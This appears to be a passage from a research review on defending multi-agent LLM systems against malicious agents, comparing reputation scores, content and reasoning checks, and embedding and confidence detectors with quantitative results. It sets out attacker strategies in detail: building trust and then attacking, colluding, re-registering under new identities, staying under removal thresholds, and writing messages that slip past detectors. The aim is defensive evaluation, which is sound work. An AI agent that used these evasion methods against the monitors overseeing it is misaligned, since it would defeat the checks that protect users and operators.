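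Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured three kinds of check separately. The first searches for four text patterns, such as an instruction to ignore earlier rules. The second monitors behaviour, such as bursts of messages or repeated probing, but not the meaning of the messages. In the third, a language model reads each message and estimates the risk of five kinds of attack. The combined system flags a message if any of the three checks does.

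They tested the checks on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by another language model. The attacks included hidden instructions, attempts to steal data and false statements.

| Check | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| Behaviour | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters) | 11.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 2.2% | 43.4% |
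| All three, with Gemma 4 | 16.8% | 83.8% |
| All three, with Qwen3 | 11.6% | 55.2% |

Adding the other checks to Gemma produced 27 more false positives and caught no additional attacks. Qwen produced far fewer false positives than Gemma, partly because its risk scores tend to be lower. When Gosmar and Dahl lowered Qwen's thresholds using half of the messages and tested it on the other half, it caught 69% of attacks instead of 40%, but flagged 4.1% of harmless messages instead of 1.6%. A false positive rate therefore needs to be read together with the false negative rate.

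These rates are probably higher than in ordinary traffic, because Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made the harmless messages difficult to classify. All 50 harmless messages that the text patterns flagged contained a suspicious phrase. Some of the harmless messages quoted attacks, so an agent that quotes an attack to warn its peers could be penalised.

The behavioural check had little conduct to judge in this test because almost every conversation was a single message. In a separate test with 100 longer conversations, it caught 40 of the 50 malicious ones but also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones. These were exactly the 25 in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. Of the three checks, this one is the most like a reputation record, because it judges conduct over time. A longer history wouldn't have corrected the mistake, since an agent whose job requires repeated questions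 would keep triggering the check.

The test is less informative about checks on reasoning, which can go wrong in other ways. An agent might find the square root of 42.25 by writing it as 169/4 and taking the root of the numerator and denominator, which gives 13/2, or 6.5. A weak checker that expects a different method might reject this. Another agent might correctly answer "6.5" without showing any reasoning, so *PeerGuard*'s check would have nothing to compare with the answer.

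A correct claim can also lack evidence. In Ghosh's test of messages with attached proof, the receiver did not accept about one in six honest messages, usually marking them unproven. Marking a message unproven does less harm than rejecting it if the receiver then asks for more evidence. If the receiver treats the claim as false, it penalises an honest sender for a missing document or log entry.

### The lone dissenter who is right

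Sometimes the agent that disagrees with everyone else is the only one with the right answer. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions from six datasets. The debate ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions (39.1%), and the dissenter was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). A defence that treated every dissenter as suspicious would therefore have penalised a correct agent in about a quarter of the splits.

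Scores that reward agreement with the group have this problem, and so do anomaly scores that measure distance from the average reply. A record of correct answers can have the opposite effect. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Two agents with 70% accuracy choose the first, and one with 95% accuracy chooses the second. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the agents' errors are independent, the odds in favour of the dissenter are

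$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.3 \times 0.3}{0.05 \times 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 3.5,$$

so the dissenter has a 78% chance of being right. The record can support this agent even if nobody is able to follow its argument. If the dissenter's past accuracy were only 60%, its chance of being right would be about 22%, and only the content of its argument could justify siding with it.

Content checks don't reliably recognise a correct dissenter either. He, Qiao and colleagues had a language model read each debate and decide whether to overturn the majority. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) reports that only 42.7% of the reversals were correct and that accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. That works out to about 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones. One likely reason is that the judging model made some of the same errors as the debaters.

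He, Qiao and colleagues did better with a small statistical model that used 22 features of the debate, including whether the dissenter kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. When this model overturned the majority, it was right 81.2% of the time. That figure may be optimistic, because they chose the threshold for each dataset to maximise the gain. But it suggests that how an agent argues within one debate can help distinguish a useful dissenter from a mistaken one, without any record from earlier tasks.

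Debate can also remove dissent before a defence can use it. Shu asked seven models to judge whether programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, at least one judge dissented on about two-thirds of the programs that the group got wrong, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous.

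Only 11.8% of individual verdicts changed in the first round, but this was enough to raise unanimity because many groups had only one or two dissenters and 96.3% of the changes were towards the majority. Persuasion doesn't seem to have been the main cause. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose by about 80% as much as when they saw both the verdicts and the reasoning. When they saw the verdicts but no reasoning, it rose by about 92% as much.

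The 291 programs were easier than average because Shu had to drop any program for which a model gave an unreadable verdict, and models did so more often on disputed programs. Debate does not always silence a correct minority. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that, on logic puzzles, agents in a correct minority kept their position more readily than agents in a wrong minority corrected theirs.

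Still, Shu's results support collecting answers and checking them before the agents see one another's verdicts. They are also a reason to base each agent's record on its first answer, as Abedini and colleagues do.

### Which mistakes can be undone

When the evidence against an agent is weak, reducing its weight is safer than removing it. Suppose three honest agents correctly answer 6.5 and two attackers answer 6, but the defence wrongly flags one of the honest agents. Removing that agent ties the vote at two to two, while halving its weight lets the correct answer win by 2.5 to 2.

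Removing an agent is especially harmful when the agents have different jobs. Xu and colleagues tested a team of five specialist agents that answered questions by finding and combining information from several documents. AcMAS normally corrects a suspicious agent by moving its activations towards their normal average. With this correction, the team produced a final answer in 98% of cases. When the same detector isolated suspicious agents instead, this fell to 68%. These figures include wrong answers, so they measure only whether the team could still finish its work.

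The correction is also gentler when the evidence is weak. Its strength depends on the agent's distance $\delta$ from normal activations:

$$\lambda = \frac{\delta - 0.12}{0.35 - 0.12},$$

with limits at 0 and 1. An honest agent just over the threshold, at 0.14, would move only about 9% of the way towards the average. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't correct an agent that runs on another company's server.

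An isolated agent struggles to recover because it can't earn trust if nobody reads its messages. A defence could keep grading those messages without delivering them, and restore the agent after enough good ones. SentinelNet simply clears its blacklist after each debate. In DynaTrust, the copy that replaces an isolated agent can earn trust quickly, and in one run its trust reached about 0.95 within three turns.

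Logic-based defences have an advantage here because they can identify which claim failed. Xie and colleagues' checker returns a rejected message with the evidence against it, so an honest agent can correct the message or provide a better source. A trust score of 0.28 doesn't show the agent what to correct or dispute. A record-based defence could also allow appeals, but it would have to keep the reasons for each verdict and remove the penalty if the verdict was wrong.

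An appeal against a penalty should go to a different checker or rely on new evidence. Gosmar and Dahl ran Gemma twice on all 1,000 messages and got identical verdicts, so an appeal that only reran Gemma would have corrected none of its 57 false positives.

### What to measure

DynaTrust's results suggest that keeping a record of each agent's behaviour can reduce the mistakes of a one-off check, but they don't show whether the remaining mistakes fall repeatedly on the same honest agents. A useful test would give reputation systems and reasoning checks the same judge and set their thresholds so that both missed the same share of attacks. It would follow each honest agent for several hundred tasks, in groups with zero, one or three attackers.

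The main result should be the number of correct messages that each defence blocked from reaching the group, including those lost while an agent was isolated. These should be counted separately for terse agents, agents with unusual methods and correct dissenters. The test should also measure how long each wrongly penalised agent took to regain its influence. If the judge's mistakes are mostly random, the reputation record should block fewer correct messages. If the judge keeps misjudging the same agents, a content check that allows appeals should do better.

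## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the attackers described so far did not adapt to the defence they faced. A more capable attacker would study the defence first. If the system scores agents on past behaviour, the attacker can behave well until the group trusts it, split the attack with allies, or return under a new name. If the system checks reasoning instead, the attacker can write messages that the check is likely to accept, and try again when one fails.

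### Building up trust and then using it

In an on-off attack, an agent answers honestly until its score is high and then starts to attack. Under the beta formula, an agent with 100 good results and no bad ones has a score of 101/102, or 0.99. After $s$ bad results, the score is

$$\frac{101}{102+s},$$

which falls to half its earlier value only when $s$ reaches 102. The agent can therefore give about 100 wrong answers before its trust halves. If each bad result counts as ten, about 10 are enough. In general, halving the score of an agent with $r$ good results takes $(r+2)/\Psi$ bad ones, where $\Psi$ is the penalty factor, so a record twice as long pays for roughly twice as many attacks. Raising $\Psi$ shortens the attack but also isolates more honest agents, as DynaTrust's formula showed.

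Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor limits how much trust an agent can build up. If each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, the record never holds more than the equivalent of 20 results. About 15 bad answers halve the score, however long the agent had behaved well. But the bad answers also lose weight over time, and after 45 more good ones the score is back above 0.9.

Reputation scores don't stop an attacker that needs to succeed only once. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds of $10 correctly and then approves a fraudulent refund of $10,000. Even with a tenfold penalty, its score falls only from 0.99 to 0.90. Giving more weight to expensive mistakes would lower the score further, but only after the money was gone. Limiting an agent to refunds of about the size it has handled before would help more.

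Supporters of reputation records can reply that the attacker had to do 100 tasks properly first, which benefits the group. That takes real effort for a human fraudster, but a language-model agent may need very little to answer 100 easy questions correctly.

### Why a divided group is easier to beat

A single trusted attacker rarely wins a vote, so attackers have a reason to collude. Suppose three attackers with a weight of 1 each agree on a wrong answer, while seven honest agents with an average weight of $w$ all give the right one. The attackers win only if

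$$7w < 3,$$

which means that $w$ must be below 3/7, or about 0.43. A group of fairly reliable agents will normally have a higher average than that, so three attackers can't outvote seven honest agents that agree.

On a hard question, however, honest agents often disagree, and their mistakes tend to be spread over several answers, while colluding attackers can always put their full weight behind one. If four honest agents find the right answer and the other three make three different mistakes, the attackers win whenever the four have an average weight below 3/4. Attackers do even better when they back a mistake that honest agents share. If five honest agents are right and two give the same wrong answer, attackers who support that answer bring its total to $3+2w$ against $5w$ for the right one, where $w$ is the weight of each honest agent, so they win whenever $w$ is below 1.

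The programming tests by Zhang and colleagues probably show this effect. Without an attack, majority voting solved 83% of the tasks with their mixture of seven strong and three weak agents. When the three malicious agents attacked together, this fell to 45–48%, although the honest agents still had seven of the ten votes. The voting rule combines support for programs with the same structure, but seven honest agents can solve a task with seven different programs, so three matching bad programs can win the vote.

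Attackers can also take turns. If there are three attackers and one attacks on each task, each has a bad result only a third of the time, and its beta score settles near 0.67 instead of falling towards zero. This makes the attackers harder to identify, but only one of them pushes the wrong answer on any task, so taking turns is more useful for persuading other agents during a debate than for winning a vote.

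### New names and many copies

An agent gains by leaving and coming back under a new name whenever its score is lower than a newcomer's. With the beta formula, 10 good results and 30 bad ones give a score of 0.26, and a new name resets it to 0.5. Starting newcomers at a lower score reduces this gain, but it also makes honest newcomers wait for influence. In MiniRep, a newcomer's long-term quality starts at 0.30. A newcomer whose answers all have a quality of 0.9 needs 12 answers to reach 0.6 and 60 to reach 0.8.

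Making new identities expensive avoids this delay. In *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026), every agent registers on a blockchain with a deposit, and the system records any penalties taken from it. A deposit deters an attacker only if it is larger than the expected gain from an attack, and one that large could also keep out small honest developers. Kumal and colleagues didn't test the deposits against returning agents, since the attackers in their simulation never came back after removal.

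One operator can also register many copies of an agent and present them as independent, which is called a Sybil attack. In a plain weighted vote, 15 newcomers, each with a weight of 0.5, outvote seven fully trusted agents by 7.5 to 7. MiniRep's limit on agents that share a model would give 15 equal copies the combined weight of only 1.43 copies, and 100 copies the weight of 2.35.

Zhang and colleagues tested one arrangement in which the malicious agents ran on three different models, Qwen-Max, Qwen-Flash and GLM. The limit therefore grouped them with honest agents that ran on the same models, and never with one another.

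### MiniRep against attackers with good records

Zhang and colleagues drew their seven attacks from older research on reputation systems and on software testing.

| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | Give the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
| Optimised coordinated | Look for the wrong answer with the largest estimated effect on the result |
| Diverse collusion | Give different answers that support the same wrong conclusion |
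| On-off | Answer honestly at first, then attack on every later task |
| Adaptive | Answer honestly at first, then attack with only some members at a time |
| Arithmetic operator | Change one arithmetic operation in an honest answer |
| Boundary value | Change one limit or constant in an honest answer |

The last two produce errors that are easy to overlook. For example, a program meant to find pairs of numbers less than 0.5 apart might also accept pairs exactly 0.5 apart. It can then pass the example in the task description and still fail the full set of tests.

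Zhang and colleagues report the on-off and adaptive attacks in detail for HumanEval Pro, with seven strong and three weak agents. The attacks began after 30 of the 100 tasks. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed, with the best of the seven baselines chosen separately for each condition.

| Malicious agents | On-off, best baseline | On-off, MiniRep | Adaptive, best baseline | Adaptive, MiniRep |
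|---|---|---|---|---|
| From higher-ranked models | 78 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| First random choice | 81 | 82 | 82 | 79 |
| Second random choice | 79 | 82 | 80 | 83 |
| From lower-ranked models | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

MiniRep beat the best older method by 1 to 3 points in five of the eight conditions, tied with it in two, and was 3 points behind in the other. With 100 tasks, one point is a single program, so MiniRep roughly matched the best older method. That is still useful, because the best older method changed from one condition to another and a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

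The older systems differed much more from one another. Under the on-off attack, TrueSkill solved only 51–64% of the tasks in three of the four conditions, while beta reputation solved 75–76%. When the malicious agents came from the lower-ranked models, both solved about 80%, probably because those agents never earned much trust in the first 30 tasks. An on-off attack therefore needs an agent good enough to build a strong record.

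The tests were easier than their names suggest. The on-off attackers switched once and then attacked on every task, so none of them stopped to recover its score before attacking again. Zhang and colleagues had also trained MiniRep's screening models on examples of both attacks. The adaptive attack did little damage even without a reputation system, since majority voting still solved 78–81% of the tasks. Judging by the published harm rates, this attack was active on only about 31 to 49 of the last 70 tasks.

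Zhang and colleagues chose which adaptive attackers would be active by looking at MiniRep's current scores, then used the same plan against every other method. This counts in MiniRep's favour, because only MiniRep faced an attack fitted to its own scores.

MiniRep also worked against unfamiliar attacks. The screening models had been given no examples of the arithmetic and boundary attacks, but accuracy on MATH was 61.0% under the first and 62.4% under the second, compared with an average of 62.1% under the five familiar attacks. However, these attackers weren't trying to deceive the verifier, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers with access to the screening models. If an attacker could reliably deceive the verifier, the same verdict would both raise the weight of its current answer and improve its record.

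### An attacker that passes the warm-up questions

Abedini and colleagues tested an attacker that recognised the ten warm-up questions, answered them correctly and then began to mislead the group. They call this the worst case, because a real attacker might not know which questions count. The table shows attack success, averaged over both sets of questions and all three positions in the network.

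| Model | No defence | Warm-up questions only | Warm-up questions and sparse updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 46% | 17% |

With fixed scores, every model did worse than with no defence. GPT-OSS-120B went from being the hardest model to mislead to the easiest. Its agents were told to follow their most trusted peers, and were probably better at this than the weaker models. A wrong trust score can therefore do serious harm, because it gives the attacker authority it wouldn't otherwise have.

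Grading a random fifth of the later questions undid much of this damage, but three of the five models were still easier to mislead than without a defence. Abedini and colleagues conclude that continuous updates eventually detect the attacker, which seems too optimistic for those three.

The published settings help explain the delay. An attacker that leaves the warm-up with a trust of 1 still has about 0.61 after three graded errors, which take 15 questions on average. An honest agent with eight correct warm-up answers starts at 0.64, so the attacker takes about 15 questions to fall to roughly that level.

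Random grading stops an attacker from predicting which answers will affect its score. But an attack on a single question has an 80% chance of going ungraded, and an attack on five questions has a 33% chance of going ungraded on all five. Abedini and colleagues mention an attacker that interferes only with particular decisions unlike the warm-up questions. A record of general accuracy would give little warning of such an attack.

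### How quickly DART isolates an attacker

Kumal and colleagues measured how honest work delays an attacker's removal. They simulated 150 rounds with 19 honest agents and three malicious ones, which began their attacks at round 30. After each task, DART computes an anomaly score:

$$B = 0.30(1-s) + 0.25(1-q) + 0.25(1-V) + 0.10(1-M) + 0.10D.$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, $q$ is a quality rating from GPT-4o, and $V$ is the result of a separate check, such as running tests. $M$ measures how well the agent's skills match the task, and $D$ measures how late the work was. DART permanently removes an agent if its average $B$ over its last five tasks reaches 0.65.

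| Share of work the attacker corrupted | Round of removal | Rounds after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 2 |
| 70% | 41 | 11 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |

DART removed no honest agents in this simulation. The share of successful tasks was 100% before the attack, 87.6% from round 30 to round 64, and 99.8% afterwards. DART also kept 99.3% of the corrupted work out of later steps. It did this by checking each piece of work, so the protection didn't depend on having already removed the attackers.

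Unlike a long-run average, the five-task window prevents hundreds of earlier successes from delaying an agent's removal. But the threshold is lenient. A failed task by a punctual agent with suitable skills scores at most about 0.81, so once an agent has five tasks on its record, DART removes it only if at least four of the last five failed. An agent that never fails more than three of any five consecutive tasks stays in the group indefinitely. The attacker that corrupted 60% of its work was presumably caught because its failures happened to fall close together.

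Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker that knows the threshold could stay below it, and that they haven't tested this. Their simulation is also weak evidence about attackers that have earned trust. The researchers meant the first 29 rounds to let attackers build trust, but the most aggressive one still had a reputation of 0.50, the starting value for every agent, when it attacked.

Changing the settings reduces one problem but worsens another. In separate simulations, detection took an average of 6.1 rounds with a window of three tasks and 48.0 rounds with a window of 20. A threshold of 0.35 shortened detection to 7.3 rounds but removed 13.2% of honest agents. Thresholds of 0.55 or more removed no honest agents, but detection took up to 15.7 rounds.

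### Malicious messages that resemble honest ones

Content checks such as G-Safeguard judge a message by its embedding, a vector that represents the text. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, ICML 2026) shows that this stops working well when malicious messages resemble honest ones.

Their proof concerns detectors that give each message a score and accept it if the score is at least zero. Suppose every honest message scores at least $\gamma$, and moving a vector by a distance $d$ changes its score by at most $Ld$. The detector must then accept every message within a distance of

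$$\frac{\gamma}{L}$$

from an honest one. With $\gamma = 3$ and $L = 10$, for example, this distance is 0.3. Zhang, Zheng and Chen argue that training on obvious attacks tends to make $\gamma$ large, because the two kinds of message are easy to tell apart. A detector can therefore do very well on crude attacks and still accept many subtle ones.

They tested this with three attacks. Two kept the malicious messages close to honest ones, and the third made the honest agents disagree, so their messages became more varied. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the three attacks. GUARDIAN is a detector that tracks how messages change between rounds, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

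| | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 65.0% | 87.2% | 67.0% |
| Attack, no defence | 38.8% | 58.6% | 38.3% |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 39.3% | 66.7% | 23.3% |
| Attack, GUARDIAN | 32.6% | 46.2% | 20.2% |
| Attack, confidence scores | 52.7% | 77.7% | 56.0% |

On BBH, both G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN did worse than no defence, probably because they removed honest messages and left malicious ones in place. But with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, G-Safeguard raised accuracy under attack from 80.6% to 89.3%. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, G-Safeguard did better than no defence in six and GUARDIAN in only two.

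The distances between messages help explain these results. In an obvious attack, the average distance between an honest and a malicious message was 0.236, compared with 0.198 between two honest messages that supported different answers. In the attack that kept malicious messages closest to honest ones, these distances were 0.156 and 0.162. Malicious messages in that attack looked no more unusual than honest disagreement, so a stricter detector would also have removed more honest dissenters.

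Zhang, Zheng and Chen propose using the model's confidence as well as the text. A language model writes one token at a time, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The uncertainty at one step is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. The defence averages the most uncertain steps in a message and converts the result into a confidence score. It then either withholds messages with low confidence or attaches the score and instructs the receiving agents to give uncertain messages less weight.

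This defence was the best of those tested in all nine combinations, but it has weaknesses. The owner needs the token probabilities, and an attacker that runs its own model could report false ones. Honest agents are also uncertain about hard questions. The three attacks were designed to defeat embeddings, and an attacker that knew about the confidence scores might learn to write false messages with high confidence. The defence therefore still needs to be tested against attacks designed to defeat it, as the older detectors were.

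Confidence also becomes less informative as a discussion continues, because honest agents begin to repeat the attacker's claims. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, the confidence signal fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third. When the system withheld suspicious messages from the start, the signal was still 0.75 in the third round. Attacks succeeded more often in dense networks, with a success rate of 48% when every agent could read every other, compared with 18% in a chain.

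These results are evidence mainly against detectors that judge a message by how closely it resembles other messages. A message can look honest and still contain a claim that a direct check would expose. To get past a check on the claims themselves, an attacker needs a false premise that the checker can't look up or an error that the checker is too weak to detect.

### What each family can do about the other's weakness

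A content check without a memory also lets a rejected attacker try again. Suppose a check catches 80% of bad messages and its mistakes are independent. An attacker with five attempts has a 67% chance of getting at least one message through. Blocking an agent after two rejections lowers that chance to 36%, and requires only a record of the check's own verdicts.

The benefit depends on identities being hard to replace. An attacker with ten identities has 20 attempts under the same rule and a 99% chance of success. The evidence that Xie and colleagues' checker sends back with a rejected message also helps a malicious agent learn what the checker can detect.

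A record is less helpful if the system uses it to remove only agents that attack nearly all the time. The system that He and colleagues built removes an agent only after flagging more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions. Suppose an attacker sends one message per question and attacks on half of the questions, and the check flags 80% of its attacks and 10% of its ordinary messages. The check will then flag about 45% of its messages, and the chance of 17 or more flags in a given set of 20 is only about 0.03%. The check still blocks most of the attacks, but the system hardly ever removes the attacker.

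He et al. consider possible adaptive attacks in an appendix. Their main results come from four attacks that earlier papers had introduced for other purposes. The system's perfect removal rate in those tests is therefore evidence about persistent attackers, not about attackers that adapt to the attention scores.

SentinelNet starts each debate afresh, which prevents one form of on-off attack but also means that an attacker is not penalised for dishonesty in earlier debates. Within a debate, the attacker only needs to score higher than enough honest agents to stay off the blacklist. An attacker that knows how the detector scores replies would be a harder test than the three unfamiliar attacks that Feng and Pan tried.

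Combining reputation scores with checks on reasoning makes an attacker's task harder, provided the two use different evidence. Even a trusted attacker would then have to send a message that passes the check, and an attacker whose messages often fail would lose the trust it needs.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would give the attacker full knowledge of each defence, including its formulas, thresholds and checking model, and let the attacker adapt to each one separately with the same number of attempts. An attack designed for one system and replayed against another, as in the MiniRep experiments, makes the second system look safer than it is.

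Each run should last at least several hundred tasks, so that attackers have time to gain trust, exploit it and regain it. A few tasks should matter much more than the rest, because an attacker with a good record would save its attacks for them. Experimenters should also vary the price of a new identity, since a defence that works at $100 may fail at one cent.

Researchers should test defences that score agents on their record, defences that check agents' reasoning, and combinations of the two against attackers who adapt to the defence. The tests should use groups that debate for several rounds, with thresholds set so that each defence penalises the same share of honest work.

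The main measure should be total damage over the run, because detection time can mislead. An attacker removed after two rounds may already have approved the $10,000 refund, while one that is never removed may have done no damage because a check blocked all its messages.
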